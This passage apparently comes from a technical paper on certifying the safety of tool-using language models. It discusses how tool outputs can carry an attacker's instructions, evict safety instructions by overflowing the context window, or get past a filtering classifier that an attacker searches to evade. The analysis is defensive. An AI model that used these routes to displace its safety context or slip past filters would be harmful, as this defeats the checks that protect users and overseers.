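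### Limits on what a tool may return

If $Y$ is unrestricted, the condition cannot be met for most useful safe sets, because the output could be any text, including forbidden text or an attacker's instructions. The proof therefore has to assume limits on $Y$, and the software should enforce as many of them as it can.

Length is one such limit. In Pakniyat's model, an output appended to the context pushes out the oldest tokens, which may include the user's request and the safety instructions. An output of 1,024 tokens would fill GPT-2-small's window and replace the entire context. The length limit therefore has to leave room in the window for everything the safety argument relies on.

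The form of a tool's output is almost as easy to control. If a tool may return only a date, a number or one of a few status messages, an automaton can check the output before it enters the context. The software can replace anything else with a fixed error message, which must also satisfy the condition. But the number of possible histories multiplies with each call, so a tool with only three possible messages can produce 59,049 different histories in ten calls. A search over strings has no probabilities for these branches, so it has to assume the worst permitted output at each call.

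Free text, such as a web page, is much harder to limit. A classifier can filter it, but the proof then depends on the classifier's errors. If the probability that an output violates the assumed limits is at most $\delta$ at each call, whatever happened in earlier calls, these violations add at most $N\delta$ to the risk over $N$ calls. An error rate measured on ordinary web pages does not justify this assumption when an attacker can search for a page that the classifier misses.

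Pakniyat's framework specifies where an external output enters the context, but it places no limit on that output and contains no safety certificate. He leaves to future work a detailed stochastic treatment of tool-using models and the effect of external information on errors. He also leaves open how to estimate the error rates in his assumptions for a particular model, decoder and task.
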